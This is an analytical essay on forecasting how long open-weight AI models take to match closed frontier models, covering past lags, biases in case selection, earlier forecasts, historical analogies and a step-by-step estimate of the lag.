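Since early 2025, the best simple way to forecast how far open-weight models will trail the leaders has been to assume that the next lag will equal the previous one. Before then, that rule would have done badly. The table tests it on how long open-weight developers took to match three well-known closed models.

| Leader's model | Forecast (the previous lag) | Actual lag |
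|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 months, from GPT-3 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | 16 months | 4.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 months | 4.8 months |

The forecasts were off by about 7 months, 12 months and two weeks. The comparison is rough because each lag comes from different tests. One good forecast out of three could also be luck.

Using past lags to predict the next one assumes that the next capability resembles earlier ones in the factors that determined how quickly rivals replicated them. It also assumes that the recorded cases are representative. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

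### People remember the cases that somebody matched

R1 is famous because it matched o1 in mathematics within months. People rarely cite o1's advance on WeirdML, which no open model had matched after 11 months. A list of well-known examples will therefore overrepresent quick matches.

Analysts have to choose which cases to count, and the trend in catch-up times depends on that choice. SemiAnalysis found that catch-up times halved with each era of language models, counting from the first closed model of the era. But it also reports that DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o, the last leading model of the first era, in December 2024, a little over seven months after GPT-4o's release. If that case represents the first era, the lag rises slightly in the second, to 8.5 months. SemiAnalysis has a reason for its choice, since OpenAI built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

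The halving also can't continue for long. After a lag of 4.8 months, the next two would be 2.4 and 1.2 months, which may be less time than a follower needs just to train a new model. Lags that short would require followers to start work before the leader announces anything.

### The average leaves out the gaps still open

Suppose followers matched three capabilities after 3, 4 and 5 months, and a fourth remains unmatched after 12. The average of the matched cases is 4 months. The fourth will take at least 12, so the true average is at least

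(3 + 4 + 5 + 12) / 4 = 6 months.

If rivals take an average of 4 months to match three capabilities and 20 months to match a fourth, the average lag is 8 months. A forecaster can estimate this average when the fourth has gone unmatched for only 12 months, by assuming that an unmatched capability has the same chance of being matched every month. The estimate is the total months of waiting divided by the number of matches, or (12 + 12) / 3 = 8 months.

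The median is more robust here because it stays at 4.5 months for the four cases, however long the fourth takes. But it doesn't show that an occasional capability may take years.

In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, no open model had matched it. An average lag based only on models that had already been matched would therefore have left out GPT-4, the most important case.

A gap that is still open may turn out to be short, though. When OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, Epoch AI found it 20 percentage points ahead of the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, on GPQA Diamond's science questions, and 29 points ahead on a set of hard mathematics problems. R1 closed most of the science gap about a month later. Leaving open gaps out of the calculation is a mistake whether they later prove short or long.

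Epoch AI's daily averages suffer less from this problem, because a long wait does eventually raise them.

### A matched score isn't always a matched ability

Some of the short lags measure how long rivals took to match benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the test. SemiAnalysis claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". This is surely an exaggeration, but SemiAnalysis is contrasting R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which it considers capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. By that standard, an open model that people would use at work took much longer to arrive than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1.

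Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that in practice open models do worse with long documents, and that users have to restart them more often during long tasks than they do with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. But he doesn't think open models are a fundamentally different class of model, and he finds them much closer to the leaders than many people would have expected.

A forecast therefore has to specify the task, because rivals might match a model on contest mathematics in four months but not on a week of unsupervised programming.

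### The conditions may have changed

Early followers could work from published methods, but the leaders have since stopped publishing most of theirs. For this reason, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 "far more divergence ahead" between laboratories, between countries, and between open and closed models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes the prediction and judges that it was not holding up, because Epoch AI then estimated that open models were only about a year behind closed ones. The lag since then has been months, which is further evidence against the prediction.

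Aschenbrenner was right that leaders would share less, but his forecast that this would hold followers back has so far been wrong. Followers probably kept up by finding substitutes, including one another's papers and the outputs of the leaders' models. His forecast could still prove right, since lags measured from public releases don't include models that leaders keep to themselves.

Compute may be harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and that by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times as much. A well-funded start-up could have matched Anthropic's budget in 2023, but few companies could now.

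A follower doesn't need the leader's whole budget, because much of it pays for serving customers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one at scale. He thinks the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, since developers eventually need revenue to keep investing. As of mid-2026, he saw no sign that this need for revenue had limited open models in general.

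### How earlier forecasts turned out

#### A zero gap on 3 December 2026

On 22 June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the line and found that it reached zero on the date in the title.

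Dborin doubted the result and repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag had barely changed, at just under 5 months. Most of the improvement had come in coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags had grown moderately. The 18 measures aren't independent, because some are composites of others.

On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on the Progress Index, with a score of 337 against 368 for the best closed model. Dborin had used a different index, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was also well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the rebuilt version of that index, so the change of index doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong.

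The flat average of almost 5 months was slightly closer to the 3.1 months that Raschka measured. An even simpler forecast, that the lag would stay at its June level, would have done better than either. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the Intelligence Index, shows a lag of 3.4 months in June, when GLM-5.2 led the open models. That forecast would have been off by about ten days, allowing for the change of index.

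The same page shows that the lag fell from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 2.2 in April 2026, but had risen again by June. The straight-line projection was risky because much of the fall was recovery from an unusually large gap, and a line drawn from such a peak tends to exaggerate later progress.

#### Cottier's predictions of 2022

In his study of GPT-3's rivals, Ben Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three top developers' publication decisions would be more closed, on average, in each following year than in 2022. He gave a 65% chance that Google would openly publish fewer of its best language models. Both predictions look right. Google and OpenAI still release some weights, but not those of their best models. For instance, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8 and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later without releasing its weights, a score of 150.0.

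Cottier also gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would keep matching the best results within a year and deliberately spread those capabilities. Strictly, this failed once, because the first open match for GPT-4 took 16 months. Since then, open developers have comfortably met the one-year standard on general indexes. Cottier named Meta as a candidate, but Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service, and Chinese companies now release most of the leading open models.

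He thought it more likely than not that this sharing would shrink substantially after five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead or because even willing developers would consider open release too risky. Nobody can check that prediction before late 2027.

#### Llama 4

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME, reporting on the study, wrote that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 openly, which was widely expected. Mark Zuckerberg had written that July that he expected future Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry".

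The gap shrank, but not because of Llama 4. SemiAnalysis recalls that DeepSeek's R1 created optimism about open models, which Llama 4 Maverick soon ended after Meta released it in April 2025. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on its Capabilities Index. The 2024 estimate of a year used different measures, so the size of the drop is approximate.

#### What the better forecasts had in common

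Epoch AI's average lag of three months was a good forecast of the next one. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a slight widening. Averaging over many releases reduces the effect of any one unusual model, and conditions had not changed much between the two measurements.

Forecasts of a large change in either direction have been less accurate. Interconnects notes that many people expected the leaders' much greater resources to widen the gap, but puts it at about six months and "holding steady". Dborin's line implied that the gap would narrow, which was also wrong. This record covers less than two years and only public models, so it is weak evidence about what happens when something important changes.

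### How AI compares with technologies that followers copied quickly

The conditions that made copying fast in earlier technologies give some idea of which changes would matter.

| What made copying fast | Earlier example | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The follower had the industry it needed | German shipyards after *Dreadnought* | Partly: Chinese developers are short of advanced chips |
| Its own programme was already running | American rockets before Sputnik | Yes, at all the large developers |
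| It could learn from people who had done it | The TEA laser | Easily within the United States, less easily from China |
| It could study a working example | The Nene jet engine | Yes for models on sale, no for unreleased ones |
| The target stood still | The first Soviet atomic bomb | Yes for a fixed capability, no for the frontier |

A capability that customers can already buy meets most of these conditions, so the short lags of the past two years were probably not due to chance. A model that a leader uses only for its own research is much harder to replicate.

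Chips are the nearest equivalent to China's difficulty with turbine blades, though a developer can rent computing power abroad, which wasn't possible with a turbine-blade industry. The table also doesn't give the lag in months, and its conditions come from cases whose outcomes were already known.

### Forecasting the lag in parts

A forecaster can get a number, and see what it depends on, by estimating each thing the follower has to do:

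lag = time to recognise the direction + find a recipe + obtain compute + train + test and release

Suppose a leader starts selling a model that gained a new capability from a new stage of training. The follower is an established developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. In the easy case, the new stage works on a model the follower already has, as it did for DeepSeek. In the hard case, the follower must first train a larger model. The figures are in months.

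| Step | Easy case | Hard case | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the direction and commit staff | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Assumed |
| Find a recipe | 0.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 4 | Low: the rumour that Anthropic took two weeks to rebuild reasoning models. High: assumed |
| Obtain compute | 0 | 0 to 6 | Easy: R1's main runs used only 512 chips. Hard: low assumed, high calculated below |
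| Train | 0.4 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Easy: R1's two runs for the low figure, high assumed. Hard: Meta's 33 days for OPT-175B, and Epoch AI's three months |
| Test and release | 0.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 4 | Low: assumed. High: Meta's wait before publishing OPT-175B |
| **Total** | **1.4 to 10** | **2 to 18** | |

The six-month estimate for compute assumes that distillation cuts the tenfold shortage to about threefold. At Anson Ho's rate, the compute needed falls tenfold each year, so the remaining shortage would disappear in ln 3 / ln 10 = 0.48 years.

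The ranges for the totals are wide because the low end adds up all the best outcomes and the high end adds up all the worst. If every value within a step's range is equally likely and the steps are independent, there is an 80% chance that the total will fall between about 4 and 8 months in the easy case, and the same chance that it will fall between about 7 and 13 months in the hard case. Real delays aren't independent, since a team that struggles with the recipe will probably also train more slowly, so the true 80% ranges should be wider.

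R1's 4.3-month lag fits the easy case, but this is a weak check because some of the figures behind that case come from R1. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 after 12 months, which fits the hard case. Llama 3.1's 16-month lag is above the likely range but within the full range.

Most recent lags are at or below the low end of the likely ranges. One reason is that followers already have some of what they need on the day of the announcement. Another is that they do several things at once. A follower that looks for compute and a recipe at the same time waits only for the slower of the two, which reduces the hard case's maximum from 18 months to 14.

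The breakdown is mainly useful for showing how changed conditions would affect the forecast. If the leader stopped selling its model, the follower would lose the benefit of distillation and face the full tenfold compute shortage. In the hard case, its wait for compute could then reach 12 months, and the maximum total could reach 24 months. AI agents that write and test code would mostly shorten the search for a recipe and do much less to ease a chip shortage.

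This example measures the lag from the release of the leader's model. Measuring from the end of training would add seven months for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis calculates that it would add 114 days for Fable 5 if Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026.

Adding up steps also tends to produce estimates that are too short, because people forget steps and underestimate delays. For a capability that is on sale and needs no larger model, the recent average lag is probably a better starting point, and forecasters can use the step estimates to decide whether to raise or lower it. For a capability that a leader keeps in-house, there is no comparable public record to average, so forecasters have little choice but to estimate the steps.
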